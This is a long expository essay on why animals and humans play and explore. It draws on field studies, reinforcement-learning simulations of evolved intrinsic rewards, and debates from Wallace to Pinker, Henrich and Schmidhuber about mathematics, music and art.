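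The theory predicts that young animals will play more when they are better fed and safer, and they usually do. Besides the meerkats, *Evidence for litter differences in play behaviour* lists deer, sheep and primates that play less when they have less to eat, and calves that play less on a small milk ration. But this pattern fits both the spare-energy and the practice explanations of play, because a hungry animal would also do well to put off practice until it had eaten.

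Play slowed the macaques' growth, which should not have happened if it used only resources left over after growth. This contradicts the idea that play always relies on spare resources, but not the idea that it began that way.

Play is partly inherited, which also counts against the view that it is merely a by-product today. House mice hardly ever play, but Sharpe mentions that researchers have bred a highly playful strain from them. Since selection can change how much a species plays, we would expect it to reduce a habit that slows growth and sometimes leads to death, unless the habit is beneficial or linked to something useful. Useless play does spread in the theoretical model described earlier, but Mallpress and Špinka point out that only a small proportion of the simulated population ends up playing.

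### Survival, and how late the benefit comes

Most of these studies measured skills. Fagen and Fagen (2009), in *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, measured survival, which is closer to fitness. They watched young bears at a creek in Alaska between 1985 and 1994 and found that those that played more were more likely to survive to independence. The link remained after they controlled for the bears' condition, litter size, salmon supply and differences between mothers.

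This is still a correlation, and a hidden illness might make a cub play less and then kill it. In feral horses, Elissa Cameron and colleagues found that foals played more when their mothers were in better condition. Having a well-fed mother may make a foal both more playful and healthier, even if play does nothing for its health.

The evidence that play's benefits outweigh its drawbacks is fairly good for movement skills in macaques, suggestive for survival in bears, and poor for fighting and hunting. There is less evidence that the benefits come later in life. The macaques gained their skills while still young, and the squirrels' advantages appeared during their first months.

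The field studies do not establish that childhood play benefits animals mainly in adulthood, but this is a smaller problem for the argument than it looks. Even a delay of a few weeks is too long for an animal to learn that play was worth the effort. A young macaque that leaps about today and can cross a wider gap next month has no way of connecting the two, so selection would have to make play rewarding in itself. Computer simulations in which the reward evolves by selection can test this more directly.

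### Rats that play hide-and-seek

Animals can also learn games that don't closely resemble anything in the wild. Annika Reinhold and colleagues (2019) taught rats to play hide-and-seek with a person. *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek* describes the game and gives the number of rats as four. In some rounds, the experimenter hid, opened the rat's box by remote control and waited for the rat to find her. In others, the rat jumped out of the box and hid. The rats earned tickling and rough play instead of food, and they soon learned both roles.

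The rats also behaved differently in each role. *The neurobiology of play* reports that they rarely called when hiding and preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones, but had no such preference when seeking. This suggests they had learned more than a route to a reward.

Rats hide and search in the wild, so hide-and-seek recombined abilities they already had. The rats may also have played for company rather than for the game itself. In a later experiment of the same kind, researchers housed each rat alone so that the experimenter was its only companion. Still, the game shows that the reward of playing can lead an animal to learn rules that are no use to it outside the laboratory.

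### Why human childhood is so long

*Great Ape Childhoods* (2025), a study of bonobos and chimpanzees, describes humans as an extreme case of prolonged immaturity among primates. It notes the usual explanation, that long development gives young animals time to learn the skills they need in complex societies. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes a more specific purpose for that time.

Anyone who has to learn and also make a living must choose between trying new things, which may reveal something better, and sticking with what works, which brings more reward now. Gopnik argues that evolution has divided these jobs by age. Children explore while adults feed and protect them, then use what they have found when they grow up. She compares this to simulated annealing, a computing method that starts a search with large random jumps and gradually makes them smaller. A search that makes only small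 changes from the start can get stuck on a mediocre answer.

If she is right, children should sometimes discover things that adults miss, even though they are worse at earning rewards. In 2014, Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers, Thomas Griffiths and Gopnik showed preschool children and adults a machine that lit up when certain objects were on it. Some participants saw evidence that two objects had to be on the machine together to light it. The children were more likely to apply this rule to new objects, while the adults tended to keep assuming that one object was enough.

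Emily Liquin and Gopnik (2022) tested the other half of the prediction, with a game in which some blocks won stars and others lost them. Adults soon avoided the blocks that looked bad and ended up with more stars. Children kept trying them, lost stars, and learned more about which blocks won stars.

These experiments are good evidence that young children explore more widely than adults, but they don't show that this is why childhood is long. Adults have spent decades using light switches and door handles, where one action usually has one effect, so the adults in the first experiment may have been relying on experience that is usually right.

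A long childhood could also have evolved because energy is limited. *Evidence for energetic tradeoffs* lists brain development among the demands that limit how much energy children can use for growth. Children may therefore grow slowly because a large brain takes a lot of energy to build, and explore because they have the time. It is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing species, since animals with large brains tend to have both long childhoods and a lot to learn. An animal that took many years to build a large brain but had little to learn would count against Gopnik's account.

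## A simulation in which selection chooses the reward

In 2010, Singh and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether selection would make an activity rewarding when its benefits come only later. They tried thousands of reward functions on simulated animals and looked for the ones that led the animals to eat the most. Some of the best reward functions made the animals open empty boxes.

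### What counts as the best reward

Start with a learner, A. Give it a reward function r from a set R, and put it in a world w drawn at random from a range of possible worlds, P. It will live out a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. A separate fitness function, F, scores that history. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as

r(best) = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where w ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), w⟩

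Of the reward functions in the set, r(best) is the one whose learners reach the highest expected fitness, averaged over the worlds they might be born into. The learner receives only the reward, not the fitness score.

The set R always includes a fitness-based reward, which is given for exactly what F counts. If fitness is the number of children, this reward might be 1 at each birth and 0 the rest of the time. Because the set includes this reward, the best reward in the set can't do worse. The open questions for the experiments were whether the best reward does better and what it is given for.

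The search over reward functions represents selection, and it can use only what the worlds have in common. The learner has to discover whatever is specific to its own world.

The simulation compared the reward functions on a list, without mutation or breeding. The results can show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether a population could reach them through small changes that each improved on the last.

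### Boxes that stay empty for half a lifetime

The first world is a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold a box each, which allows six arrangements, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A box is half open for one step after the agent opens it, then fully open, at which point any food escapes. To get a meal, the agent must open a closed box and eat on the next step. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so it stays open for about ten steps on average. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves it full for one step.

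The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. The agent updates the table as it acts, usually choosing the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. None could depend on the agent's location, so a reward function could not encode where the food was.

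The search ran under two conditions. In one, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. This late-food condition is a crude version of childhood, because for half its life the agent can do nothing that adds to its fitness.

| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, late food | Best fitness-based reward, late food |
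|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

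In both conditions, agents with the best reward ate more over their lives than agents with the best fitness-based reward. The best reward included a reward for opening boxes, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. When food was available throughout, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box. In the late-food condition, it received −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 in every other hungry situation. The −0.01 still worked as a reward because the agent compares its options, and this was the least bad.

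So agents in the late-food condition spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and learned where the boxes were and how to reach them, which left them ready to eat the food when it appeared. Agents with the fitness-based reward got −0.01 in every situation during those 10,000 steps, so they had no reason to favor opening boxes over doing anything else.

The best reward also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes, eating from each in turn. This was efficient because the trip usually took less time than waiting for a box to close. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

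Even the fitness-based reward in the table encourages some exploration, because it is slightly negative when the agent is hungry. The agent's first estimates are all close to zero, so once it has received a small penalty for hunger, it rates whatever it has tried below whatever it hasn't. Fitness-based rewards that gave exactly zero for hunger did much worse.

The reward for opening boxes could also be too strong. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open for even more of their lives but ate less, because they didn't stop to eat. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had found the same thing with thirst. In their simulation, drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward made thirst unpleasant, and fitness peaked when the penalty for thirst was 0.04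 per step. With other rewards, agents were free of thirst for far more of their lives but ate less.

The researchers designed the world with boxes so that this kind of play would be useful. They set the boxes to close at a rate that made running between them the better strategy, and they let the reward depend on whether a box was open. The experiment therefore shows that selection can favour a reward for activity with no immediate use. Fieldwork is needed to find out how often real environments are like this.

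### A worm that keeps moving

In the second experiment, the agent is a bird in a three-by-three grid, which walls divide into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm until they are on the same square, and it can't remember which corridors it has just checked.

This simulated bird plans ahead, using a model of the world that it builds from experience. The model has an important flaw, which is that it predicts food in places where the bird has found food before. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird hadn't taken recently in that place.

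The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something not done recently. Birds with this reward ate about 409 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with about 61 for birds that moved entirely at random and about one for birds rewarded only for eating. After its first worm, a bird rewarded only for eating tended to get stuck where its model wrongly predicted more food. The extra reward made the bird check the corridors systematically, even though its model was no better.

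### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

An agent with unlimited foresight wouldn't need a reward for opening empty boxes. Even if it cared only about meals, it would know that food was coming and learn the way to the boxes first. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who make the same point about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about leaving descendants. Since nobody has that understanding, it helps to care about food and sex as well.

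*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested how the benefit depends on how many steps ahead the bird can plan. The corridors were the same, but the bird could now see the worm. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, so no reward helped it. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, so rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. With planning depths in between, a reward for doing what the bird hadn't done recently helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning.

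They then hid the worm again and compared the forgetful bird with one that remembered which corridors it had checked. The bird with the better memory ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful bird ate 0.075 with the exploration reward and almost none with a reward only for eating. The drive to explore therefore got the forgetful bird nearly two thirds as much food as a good memory would have.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that the advantage of a separate reward disappears as the agent's limits are removed. They don't prove this. If they are right, though, we should expect selection to have given animals rewards for things other than reproduction, because animals live short lives, perceive only part of their surroundings and remember imperfectly.

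Such a reward has to last as long as the limitation does. Engineers sometimes speed up learning with "shaping rewards", bonuses that don't change which behaviour is best and whose influence fades as the agent learns. As Singh and colleagues point out, such a bonus for opening boxes would be useful in the late-food condition only if it lasted until the food appeared. The reward their search favoured continued for 10,000 steps without any benefit, and nothing in it would have made it stop if the food had never appeared. The argument from foraging to number theory depends on a drive that persists without benefit in this way.

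### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a continuum

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. They first argue that the two can't be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the animal, because the brain produces all reward signals and both kinds depend on conditions inside and outside the animal. Harlow's monkeys needed a puzzle to work on to get an intrinsic reward, and food, an extrinsic reward, is more rewarding to a hungry animal.

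In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the agent also learns in the same way from a reward for eating and a reward for opening a box. The two differ only in how directly they lead to fitness. A meal adds to fitness immediately, while opening an empty box may help thousands of steps later. They place animals' rewards on the same scale, with sex closer to reproductive success than childhood play, though even sex only makes descendants more likely.

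This is a good account of where rewards come from, but a pupil who does mathematics out of interest still differs from one who does it for the grade, because they want different things at the time. The simulated agent values both the meal and the half-open box for their own sake, and the walk to the corner only as a means to them. By the psychologists' definition, then, the reward for eating is as intrinsic as the reward for opening boxes. Singh and colleagues use "extrinsic" to mean that a reward is closely tied to fitness.

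The review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) reverses the usual view by treating variety of action as the overall aim of behaviour and food as a means to it. An animal has to eat to keep its options open, because starvation would leave it with none. Simulated agents that maximise the variety of their future actions seek food and avoid danger without any reward for eating. But the theory doesn't explain how animals came to have this aim. An animal that wanted only variety would have little reason to feed its young, and selection would favour one that fed them.

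### Later searches for a reward

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out that testing every reward function on a list is practical only in very small worlds. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) replaced the list with a method that improves the reward in small steps during the agent's life.

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, suggested that curiosity evolved because it exposes young animals to useful experiences. They searched for a similar mechanism among short computer programs instead of tables of numbers. Each program had at most seven operations and calculated a reward from what the agent had just experienced. The researchers tried about 26,000 programs in a simple grid world and scored each by how many different squares the agent visited.

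The best program used only five operations. It trained a small neural network to predict the agent's actions and gave a high reward when the prediction changed a lot from one moment to the next. Roughly, it rewarded the agent for moving between situations that call for different behaviour. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of this idea, which the researchers had not seen in earlier work.

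In two very different settings, simulated robots in the form of a hopper and a four-legged "ant", those 16 programs did about as well as curiosity algorithms designed by people and much better than constant or random rewards. This is good evidence that one curiosity reward can be useful across many environments, but weaker evidence that selection would produce curiosity, because the search in the grid world scored agents on exploration itself.

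Alet and colleagues also searched for the best way to combine curiosity with the task reward, this time scoring agents on the task. The winning formula gave nearly all the weight to curiosity at the start of the agent's life and steadily shifted it to the task by the end. This resembles Gopnik's account of childhood, although the search could find it only because the researchers had included the agent's age as an input to the formula.

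Newer work often has language models write the reward function. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses them to write and improve rewards from evidence the agent could observe. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) builds both the reward and the agent's observations from only a measure of success. We can learn less about evolution from these methods because language models draw on human knowledge.

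*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is the closest recent successor to the experiment with the boxes. Its agents have four simple drives: to see something new, to pick things up, to put them down, and to open or close things. Metoyer searched over the strength of each drive and how quickly it returns once satisfied, and selected the combination that most helped agents learn two small games with keys and doors.

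Metoyer then tested the chosen drives on a third game that had not been used in the search. Success averaged over training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 with the drives, 0.06 with a standard novelty bonus and 0.004 with no extra reward. Only 4 of 20 agents with the drives reliably solved the game, whereas all 20 did with a hand-designed reward that specified which key and door events mattered.

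Metoyer also retrained agents on one of the original games after adding a button that instantly satisfied every drive. Average success fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of agents with no drives. The search never included such a button, so it could not have selected for drives that were safe from it. The experiment used small games and a single set of drives, but it shows how a reward that helps agents in the environments where it was selected can harm them in a new one.

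### An invented example of overshoot

A drive can also become harmful without any shortcut, because the world contains more to explore. The following example is invented, uses round numbers, and doesn't come from any of these studies.

An agent lives for 1,000 days and spends each day either foraging or exploring. A day of foraging brings in 1 unit of food, plus 0.02 units for each useful skill the agent knows. A day of exploring brings in no food but teaches the agent one new skill. Only the first 50 skills are useful. The agent's fitness is the total food it collects.

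An agent that never explores earns 1 unit a day, for a total of 1,000.

A curious agent alternates between exploring and foraging until there is nothing new to learn. Suppose there are 50 things to learn. The agent spends 50 of its first 100 days learning them and the other 50 foraging. The first foraging day brings in 1.02 units, the next 1.04, and so on up to 2, which adds up to 75.5. It then forages for 900 days at 2 units a day, which adds 1,800 and brings its total to 1,875.5.

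In a world where there is always something new, the same agent never stops alternating, so it explores for 500 days and forages for 500. Its first 50 foraging days bring in 75.5 units, as before. The other 450 bring in 2 units each, or 900, for a total of 975.5.

| Agent and world | Things learned | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Never explores | 0 | 1,000 |
| Curious, 50 things to learn | 50 | 1,875.5 |
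| Curious, endless novelty | 500 | 975.5 |

The curious agent has the same drive in both worlds. In the world of endless novelty, it learns ten times as much as in the other and ends up with about half the food, slightly less than if it had never explored. The last 450 things it learns are overshoot, because they go beyond what made the drive worth having.

If the only alternatives were this drive and no drive, selection would favor the drive even in a world where most of what the agent learned was useless. Each useless thing takes the agent a day to learn, in which it could have foraged 2 units of food, so with n things to learn (from 50 to 500) it gathers 1,975.5 − 2n units. That total stays above 1,000 until n reaches 488.

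Selection might produce something better, such as an agent that loses interest on day 100, which would earn 1,875.5 in either world. In the formula that Alet and colleagues found, curiosity instead fades gradually with age. The expected overshoot therefore depends on whether selection could produce curiosity that fades at the right time.

The example favours curiosity in some ways. The agent always meets the useful things first. If only every tenth thing were useful, the agent facing endless novelty would earn just 746. Exploring is also safe, and the agent can go without food every other day. In a real environment, hunger might force it to stop exploring. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes testing whether limited energy would keep artificial agents from getting stuck in unproductive behaviour.

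In other ways the example makes exploring look worse than it would be for a real animal. The agent lives alone, so its knowledge can't help its relatives or win it allies. The world never changes in a way that makes something it learned earlier useful. Fitness also rises with every unit of food, whereas a real animal that already has enough to raise its young may lose little by exploring instead of gathering more. And the example covers only one lifetime, while selection could weaken the drive if novelty stayed endless for many generations.

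## Mathematics, music and art, and why people can do more than survival required

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to doubt that it could explain the human mind. He said so briefly in 1869, at the end of a book review, and at length a year later. People have abilities, such as the ability to do number theory, that their ancestors apparently never used, and Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution. Few scientists today accept his conclusion, but there is still disagreement about how to explain these abilities and how much of the explanation involves curiosity and play.

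### Wallace's argument

Wallace, in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, argues roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection gives a species only what is useful to it at the time, and only as much as it needs.
2. Prehistoric people, and the living peoples he called "savages", have brains nearly as large as a European philosopher's, and therefore nearly the same mental powers.
3. Their way of life demands little more thought than an ape's.
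4. So they have powers that natural selection could not have produced.
5. A superior intelligence probably produced them, in preparation for civilisation.

Wallace based his comparison of brain sizes on skull measurements, putting "savages" at 26 and Europeans at 32 on a scale where apes scored 10. To compare mental powers he used mathematics, in which the best students at Cambridge often earned more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list. He thought a good mathematician had more than a thousand times the mathematical ability of someone who counts only to three or five, yet their brains differed in size by perhaps six to five. He made the same case about the singing voice and the sense of beauty, and compared the intelligence he believed had guided human evolution to a farmer breeding dray-horses.

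Even if the first three claims were true, the conclusion about a superior intelligence wouldn't follow, because some other unguided process might be responsible. Wallace admitted that his explanation could be wrong but thought the difficulty would remain even then. Darwin replied in *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869* that he differed "grievously" and saw no need for an additional cause.

Wallace's account of foragers' lives was heavily prejudiced. He called their singing "monotonous howling" and rated their hunting no higher than a jaguar's. But he was right that people can have a capacity for mathematics even when their society uses hardly any mathematics. A child born to foragers can learn algebra at school, and a theory of the human mind has to explain why.

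### How hard a forager has to think

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that foraging takes a great deal of thought. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved speed, armour or poison to protect itself. Humans get past these defences by working out causes and effects and by cooperating. They can invent a new trap in an afternoon, while their prey needs many generations to evolve a response. John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of living the cognitive niche.

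Pinker's best example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, recorded by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters could tell a burrow was occupied from the insects around its entrance. They smoked it with slow-burning material from old termite nests and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. After they had dug several holes and missed the animal, one man knotted a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. These skills take a long time to acquire. In the forager data that Pinker cites, men eat more than they produce until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. This delay is much longer than any in the studies of animal play, and it supports the idea that the benefits of human learning come late.

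In Pinker's account, metaphor links the thinking used to hunt armadillos with the thinking used in algebra. People say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred or that a light went from green to red. Children stretch spatial words in ways they can't have copied from adults, as in "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" Pinker argues that reasoning about places and forces has a logic that carries over to other subjects. An object's position works like the value of a variable, and a push works like a cause. A child learning to count likewise connects number words with positions along a line and with a rough sense of more and less.

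He adds that people find abstract thought hard. In most times and places they have counted exactly only up to about two, and their intuitive physics is closer to medieval theory than to Newton's. The surplus ability that puzzled Wallace takes years of schooling to bring out.

The account of foraging is convincing. The role of metaphor is less certain, since a speaker can say that the money went to Fred without picturing anything moving. Pinker also predicts that genes affecting intelligence, language and social life will show signs of selection in the human line. One of his examples is FOXP2, a gene that causes speech problems when damaged. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) looked for recent selection on it in a larger and more varied sample of people and found none, though selection could have acted earlier.

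Pinker explains how a mind that evolved for hunting could do number theory. A bigger gap for this report is that he doesn't explain why anyone would want to do it when they could be hunting for food.

### By-products and second uses

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, thought Wallace was wrong to assume that selection produces only what a species needs. In his essay *Natural Selection and the Human Brain* (1980), he argued that an organ built for one job can usually do others, just as a computer bought to run a payroll can also play chess.

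Gould and Richard Lewontin had made the general point in 1979 with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where rounded arches meet under a dome. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around the mosaics. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba (1982) then proposed the word "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection did not build for its present use. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly.

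On this view, mathematics needs no special explanation. Selection enlarged the brain for certain reasons, and a large brain can do many things unrelated to those reasons.

This explains too much. The redness of blood is a good example of a by-product because we know which molecule causes it and why that molecule is red. "Large brains can do many things" doesn't explain why nearly everyone can learn to sing a tune while long division takes years of practice. Pinker calls exaptation superfluous in explaining how the human mind evolved, but in his own account of science, people apply old abilities to new subjects, which is what Gould meant by exaptation. The two differ mainly over whether we can say in detail what the old abilities were for. Pinker tries to, which makes his version easier to test.

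### Reading, written number and what people inherit from each other

Reading is the clearest example of a skill that did not evolve by natural selection. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, and for most of that time only a small minority could read, which is too little time and too few readers for selection to have adapted the brain to reading. Yet readers of quite different scripts use nearly the same small patch of the visual system to recognise written words.

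Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults, some of whom had learned to read as children, some as adults and some never. The better they read, the more strongly one patch of the brain responded to writing. Reading appears to take over tissue there that would otherwise help to recognise objects and faces. So a skill can be fast and automatic, with its own regular place in the brain, without being an adaptation. Finding brain areas that respond to music therefore does not by itself show that music is an adaptation.

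Written number is similar. Pierre Pica and colleagues (2004) tested the Mundurukú of the Amazon, whose language has no words for exact numbers above about five. The Mundurukú could compare and add large groups of dots about as accurately as French adults, but they did badly at exact subtraction with numbers they had no exact words for. People seem to start with a rough sense of quantity and get exact arithmetic from their culture. Notation then makes the arithmetic easier. For example, 47 times 23 is easier to work out in Arabic numerals than in Roman numerals, as XLVII times XXIII.

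Joseph Henrich extends this to human ability in general in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people do well because each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds a little, which is called cumulative culture. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers ground it into flour too, but they apparently missed preparation steps that made it safe, and they grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills died, but a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

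Experiments with apes also support Henrich. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better overall than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but they did far better at learning from other people.

If Henrich is right, most of the thousand-to-one gap that Wallace attributed to inborn ability comes from what the mathematician was taught. Selection would then only have had to favour learning from others, which helps a forager every day.

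Culture can't fully explain these abilities, though, because someone had to invent what others copy, and a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn algebra. Pinker and Henrich disagree about how much the inventors understood. As Pinker says, some of the know-how in the armadillo hunt came from earlier generations and some was improvised. Much more of the knowledge in number theory comes from earlier generations, and a student today spends about fifteen years learning other people's mathematics before adding any.

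### Art and music as courtship

Darwin accepted that music was useless for survival. In a manuscript note for *The Descent of Man*, he called song one of the most mysterious human attributes, "for it leads to no good". He explained it by sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because mates prefer it. Birds sing in the breeding season, and he suspected that human ancestors had charmed each other with musical notes before they could talk. Wallace rejected this explanation, claiming without evidence that "savages" never chose wives for their voices.

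According to Zaidel (2019), the biologist Amotz Zahavi connected art with mate choice in the 1970s, and Geoffrey Miller developed the idea. In *Aesthetic fitness*, Miller (2001) argues that ornament in other species nearly always comes from mate choice and is usually a sign of good health, a good brain and good genes. Human art would be a similar sign, because a clumsy or sickly person can't easily make a fine carving. The theory would explain why people show off their art and why they admire work that is hard to do.

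Miller also points out that young men produce most of the art, music and writing that reaches the public. This is weak evidence, because for most of recorded history women had much less access to training and publishers. It also fits awkwardly with his own theory in *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, in which both sexes choose mates and both display.

A more serious objection is that women may often not have chosen their own partners. The blog Traditions of Conflict, in *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice Does Not Explain the Evolution of Art and Music*, quotes Darwin as saying that women in many societies lacked free choice, and that even where they had it, a man's wealth and position counted for a lot. Menelaos Apostolou (2007) surveyed 190 foraging societies and found that parents arranged most marriages. Parents may care less than their daughter about how well a suitor sings. Miriam Mosing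 and colleagues (2015) studied more than 10,000 Swedish twins and found little evidence that musical people had more success with partners, although modern Sweden is a poor guide to the distant past.

Courtship probably explains some performances. It does badly with lullabies, work songs and funerals.

### Art as practice and as ceremony

Other writers think art was useful in ways that had little to do with mating. Ellen Dissanayake, in *Homo Aestheticus* (1992), describes art as "making special", which means decorating, exaggerating and repeating things to set them apart from everyday life, above all in ceremonies. She thinks that doing this together helped groups face danger and stay united. She later traced the habit to the way mothers play with babies, using sing-song voices and exaggerated faces. Her main evidence is that every known society makes things special in some way and puts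 a lot of effort into it.

The literary scholar Brian Boyd argues in *On the Origin of Stories* (2009) that art is a form of play that lets people practise with patterns of sight, sound and social life, much as a play fight lets a young animal practise its movements. In his view, people keep doing it because they enjoy it, and their minds get better at handling patterns in general. If he is right, art is a direct product of the drives for curiosity and play seen in monkeys and ground squirrels.

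Neither has good evidence that art left people with more descendants. Art is universal and laborious, but so is cooking, which is not usually considered an instinct. Boyd's theory also depends on practice at one thing improving other abilities, which seldom happens. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2020) pooled 54 studies of music lessons for children and found practically no benefit for general intelligence or schoolwork when the comparison children were given another activity. A defender could reply, as with the meerkats, that all the children already played enough to get the benefit. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

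### Two theories of music

Pinker takes the opposite view of music. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he compared it to cheesecake, which people like because it concentrates fats and sugars that were worth seeking in the wild. He suggested that music similarly stimulates faculties that evolved for speech, emotional cries and making sense of sounds. In 2021 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two long replies to this kind of view, and the replies also disagreed with each other.

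In *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling*, Samuel Mehr, Max Krasnow, Gregory Bryant and Edward Hagen argue that music evolved to convey information that is hard to fake. A group that sings and dances closely in time must have spent many hours rehearsing, so its performance shows potential allies and enemies that its members can work together. A parent who sings to a baby can't easily attend to much else, so the baby can take the song as a sign that it has the parent's attention. This fits with evidence that lullabies sound alike across cultures. Constance Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) played American infants songs in languages they didn't know, and the infants relaxed more to lullabies than to other songs.

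Patrick Savage and colleagues, in *Music as a Coevolved System for Social Bonding*, argue that music evolved because making it together brings people closer. They think some form of musical custom came first, and that selection then favoured people who were good at taking part. Eiluned Pearce and colleagues (2015) followed adult evening classes for seven months and found that singing classes bonded faster than crafts or creative writing classes, though all the classes were about equally close by the end.

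Mehr and his co-authors object that the bonding theory takes the feeling of closeness for granted, without explaining why selection would make people feel closer to someone because they had kept time together. Savage's group replies that signals to rivals and babies make up only a fraction of what people do with music. Miller dismisses the bonding theory altogether. In remarks published by Edge, he gives the example of nightclubs, where he thinks people dance in a group to display themselves as individuals.

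Both objections seem fair. The signalling theory explains more clearly why selection would favour music, but the bonding theory accounts for more of the music people make. A supporter of Pinker can still say that lullabies calm babies because they are slow and soft, like soothing speech. If either of the newer theories is right, simple singing was useful from early on and isn't overshoot. A four-part fugue would still be overshoot, because lullabies and war dances don't need that complexity to work.

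### Fun as compression

None of these theories explains much about what makes a proof or a tune enjoyable at the time. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) offers a single explanation for proofs, tunes and jokes. Schmidhuber (2010) calls it a formal theory of fun in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*.

To compress data is to store it in fewer bits (ones and zeros) by using a pattern in it. A learner keeps a record of everything it has observed and continually looks for shorter ways to store it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward:

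reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. He argues that, among comparable things, an observer finds the one with the shortest description most beautiful. A thing is interesting only while the observer is still finding shorter ways to describe it. The reward is therefore a form of learning progress, measured in bits.

In an invented example, a student records how far a ball has fallen at sixteen equally spaced moments, in units that give 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 225. Eight bits can store any whole number from 0 to 255, so the list takes 128 bits.

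She first notices that the gaps between neighbouring numbers are never more than 29, so each fits in 5 bits. Storing the first number and the fifteen gaps takes 8 + 75 = 83 bits, and noting how the list works takes perhaps 15 more, for a total of 98. Then she sees that every number is the square of its place in the list, counting from zero. Suppose that rule takes 40 bits to write down.

| What she knows | Bits needed | Reward |
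|---|---|---|
| Sixteen separate numbers | 128 | none yet |
| The gaps are small | 98 | 30 |
| Each number is a square | 40 | 58 |
| The same rule, a day later | 40 | 0 |

Schmidhuber describes Newton's law of gravity as a short piece of code that compresses a vast number of observations, and says Einstein's theory compresses them further.

The same calculation works if the numbers are replaced by a tune of 16 notes, again at 8 bits each, whose second half is the first half played backwards. A listener who notices this needs to store only eight notes and a 15-bit instruction, or 79 bits instead of 128, and the 49 bits saved are her reward. She may enjoy the moment without being able to say what she noticed. Schmidhuber sees this as the main difference between art and science, because a scientist has to write the pattern down.

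The saving in a joke comes all at once. In "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest", the last two words cover both the man's boredom and his trouble with money. The theory also covers at least some play, since Schmidhuber reports that he learned to juggle as an adult and saw himself grinning in the mirror each time he kept the balls up a little longer.

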